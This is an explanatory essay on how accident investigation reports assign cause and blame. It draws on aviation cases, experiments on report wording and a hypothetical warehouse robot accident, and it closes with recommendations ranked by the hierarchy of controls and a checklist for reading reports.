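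*Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, argues for dropping the heading "Causes" because that section is often the only part journalists read. It names Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay as countries whose investigators already avoid the word. The federation has an interest in this change, because its members' errors often appear under that heading. Changing the heading may also not achieve much by itself. The BEA's report on Flight 447 opened with a list of events, and five of the six still concerned the crew.

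The Australian Transport Safety Bureau also changed what it asks investigators to identify. Its *Investigation report terminology* reserves "safety issue" for a problem with an organization or a system, not with one person or with the conditions at a particular moment. An operator's error can still be a contributing factor, but not a safety issue that somebody has to fix.

### Experiments on report style

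Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, tested whether a report's style affects the remedies readers choose. They gave each of 93 construction company employees one of three reports on the same real accident, assigned at random, and asked for three recommendations. In the accident, a fitter on a scaffold knocked a tool loose, and it fell 16 meters without hurting anyone. The tool had no lanyard, although the workers' own risk assessment called for one.

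| Report | Responses focused on people | Calls for punishment | Changes to the physical workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original report, centered on the workers' errors | 27 (28%) | 4 | 7 |
| An analysis of strengths and weaknesses in the system | 8 (8%) | 0 | 16 |
| The accounts of the people involved, in their own words | 5 (5%) | 0 | 6 |

One reader of the original report recommended dismissing the whole mechanical crew. Of the 27 responses that focused on people, 15 only repeated the finding, as in "Workers should have used the tool lanyards", and proposed no remedy.

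The personal accounts produced the least blame but no more physical changes than the original report. An investigator who wants better equipment may therefore need to describe the equipment's faults, not just treat the workers sympathetically.

The experiment can't separate the effect of style from the effect of information, because the two alternative reports included facts that the original had left out. Heraghty, who wrote both alternatives, worked for one of the companies. The participants also knew it was an exercise and didn't have to defend their recommendations to a boss.

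A larger German experiment, von Schneidemesser and Caviola's *Language Matters*, separates the two effects better. Its 1,537 participants each read one of three versions of an invented news story about a driver who killed a pedestrian. The first used common newspaper phrases, such as a pedestrian "hit by a car". The second made the driver the subject of active sentences. The third also mentioned that the street had no pedestrian crossings and that drivers there often sped, and it left out a statement that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian.

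Readers assigned the pedestrian 48.9 percent of the responsibility in the first version, 44.4 percent in the second and 33.2 percent in the third. The change of wording lowered the pedestrian's share by about 4.5 points, and the change of content lowered it by another 11. Wording matters, but an investigator with limited time should supply the missing facts first.

Evidence about how descriptions of AI affect blame is weaker. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice killed someone. In one version the chatbot "made an error", and in the other the company's product generated a recommendation. The students rated the company's responsibility almost the same in both versions, averaging 72 and 69 out of 100. But after the analysis adjusted for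 their experience with AI, it showed that students held the company less responsible when the AI was described as acting. This is a reason to be careful with sentences like "the AI decided", but it doesn't prove that they reduce the blame placed on the company.

### One accident, two findings

Suppose that a warehouse worker sits at a desk and supervises 20 robots that carry shelves. When a robot detects something in front of it, it stops until she restarts it. One evening she restarts a robot, and it runs over the foot of a colleague who is kneeling beside it. An investigator might write:

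> The worker failed to inspect the aisle before restarting the robot, as the procedure required. A contributing factor was that the robot had not been fitted with side sensors.

Both sentences are true. The first describes only what the worker didn't do, and the second hides who decided against the sensors. A better finding would connect her actions to what the screen showed, what she had learned and what her employer expected:

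> At 7:42 p.m. robot 14 stopped. The supervisor's screen showed "Obstruction" and a picture of an empty aisle from the front camera. Her colleague was kneeling beside the left wheel, out of view. She pressed "Resume" after six seconds. She did not open the ceiling camera, which would have shown him. Other supervisors opened it for about one stop in five. The procedure required her to walk to the robot, which took about four minutes. The robots stopped about 120 times a shift, so walking to each one would have taken the whole eight-hour shift. Her trainer had taught her to rely on the front camera, and the operations manager had set a target of 30 seconds per stop. In the previous month, someone had been beside the robot in only three of roughly 2,600 stops. The manufacturer sold this model without side sensors to keep the price down.

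The longer finding is kinder to the worker, but it also includes evidence against her that the short one omits, namely the ceiling camera. It also shows that the procedure was impossible to follow, so enforcing it would not work.

### Ranking the remedies

The short finding leads most naturally to a reminder, more training or discipline. It mentions the side sensors, but it gives the manufacturer little reason to think they matter more than the worker's behavior. The longer finding supports a wider range of recommendations, with the strongest first:

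| Remedy | Who would act | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Add side sensors that block a restart while someone is beside the robot | Manufacturer | The sensors detect the person |
| Reduce the number of false stops | Manufacturer | The robot still stops for real obstructions |
| Show the ceiling camera automatically at every stop | Manufacturer | The worker looks at the picture |
| Drop the 30-second target and write a workable procedure | Operations manager | Managers keep to it when the warehouse is busy |
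| Train workers to open the ceiling camera | Warehouse | They remember, and have time, 120 times a shift |
| Send a reminder to check the aisle | Warehouse | They read it and keep acting on it |

This order follows safety engineering's hierarchy of controls, which puts removing a hazard ahead of rules and training because a physical change keeps working when people are tired, rushed or new to the job.

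Three dangerous stops a month would be 36 a year. If training got the worker to open the ceiling camera nine times out of ten, she would still restart a robot beside someone three or four times a year. Sensors that detected people 99 percent of the time would reduce that to about once in three years, even if she never looked. These percentages are invented, but an investigator could measure the real ones in a trial.

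The earlier cases are consistent with this order but don't prove it. A different control layout kept C-47 pilots from making the B-17 pilots' mistake. A course on AI didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice, and Tesla's warnings didn't keep Walter Huang off his phone. The best test would compare a redesign with training for the same hazard, and none of these cases offers that comparison.

Redesign can also go wrong, as it did with MCAS, which was an engineering solution to a handling problem. Investigators should therefore ask for new designs to be tested with realistic failures and ordinary operators. Training should rank higher among the recommendations when people lack a skill that the job will always need, such as flying an airliner by hand at high altitude.

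Each recommendation should name who has to act and describe an action that others can check. Under Annex 13, a country that receives a safety recommendation must reply within 90 days, saying what it is doing or why it won't act. A company can adopt the same rule for its own inquiries. A recommendation to "add side sensors" would be much easier to answer under that rule than one to "improve safety culture".

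### Does spreading the cause leave nobody accountable?

Some critics worry that when an accident is attributed to the whole system, nobody has to answer for it. They are right about reports that stop at phrases like "organizational weaknesses". Such a finding doesn't identify a decision or the person who made it, so it can protect managers as well as operators.

Investigators can avoid placing undue blame on operators by describing management and design decisions as specifically as the operators' actions. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the Federal Aviation Administration's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. It also cited the agency's failure to review such routes regularly and to act on recommendations.

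At least one of those recommendations was on record. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that a working group, formed after an earlier near miss, had recommended moving or removing the route. The FAA did neither. Congress or an inspector can ask who received the recommendation and why they didn't follow it. The board also considered the people on duty, recording in its analysis that one controller was handling both the airplane and helicopter positions (NTSB, 2026).

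Describing the background doesn't always make readers more lenient toward individuals. In the German experiment, 13 percent of those who read only the ordinary news story thought jail was an appropriate penalty for the driver, compared with 21 percent of those who also read about the street. The extra facts included speeding, which made drivers look worse.

Managers deserve the same fairness as operators. The warehouse's operations manager is more culpable if supervisors had complained that the 30-second target left no time to check. A safety report can record who set the target and what they knew, and leave punishment to others. Annex 13 suggests that countries consider a separate investigation for purposes other than preventing accidents.

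### Leaving out the operator

A report can also say too little about what the operators did, as the NTSB and BEA argued about the Ethiopian report on the 737 MAX. If the warehouse report left out that the supervisor didn't open the ceiling camera, other supervisors wouldn't learn how useful it is, and the designers wouldn't learn how rarely people open it. Readers who found out about the omission later might stop trusting the rest of the report.

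Investigators should record helpful actions too. The ATSB's "other findings" category can include events that "saved the day". The off-duty pilot's help on Lion Air's earlier flight would belong there.

Comments from other countries can reveal what a report leaves out. Annex 13 requires investigators to include the substance of comments they receive in time in the final report or, if the country that sent them prefers, to append them. In March 2026, ICAO announced new standards to keep conflicts of interest from stopping or compromising investigations (ICAO, 2026). These standards may help, but readers should still check who took part in the investigation.

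### Checks for reading a finished report

1. Who wrote the report, and for what purpose? Look for comments or dissents at the end, or published separately.
2. For each "failed to", does the report explain what the person did instead and what they knew at the time?
3. Does it name who designed, bought, approved or switched off each part of the system? Passive sentences are a good place to look for missing names.
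4. Would the contributing factors change your view if you read them before the probable cause?
5. Does it compare the operator with other people doing the same job?
6. How certain are the findings? The ATSB uses "likely" for a probability of 66 percent or more, but other investigators may mean something else.
7. Would the recommendations protect people if the next operator made the same mistake?
8. Does the report include the operator's mistakes, even when the design was poor?
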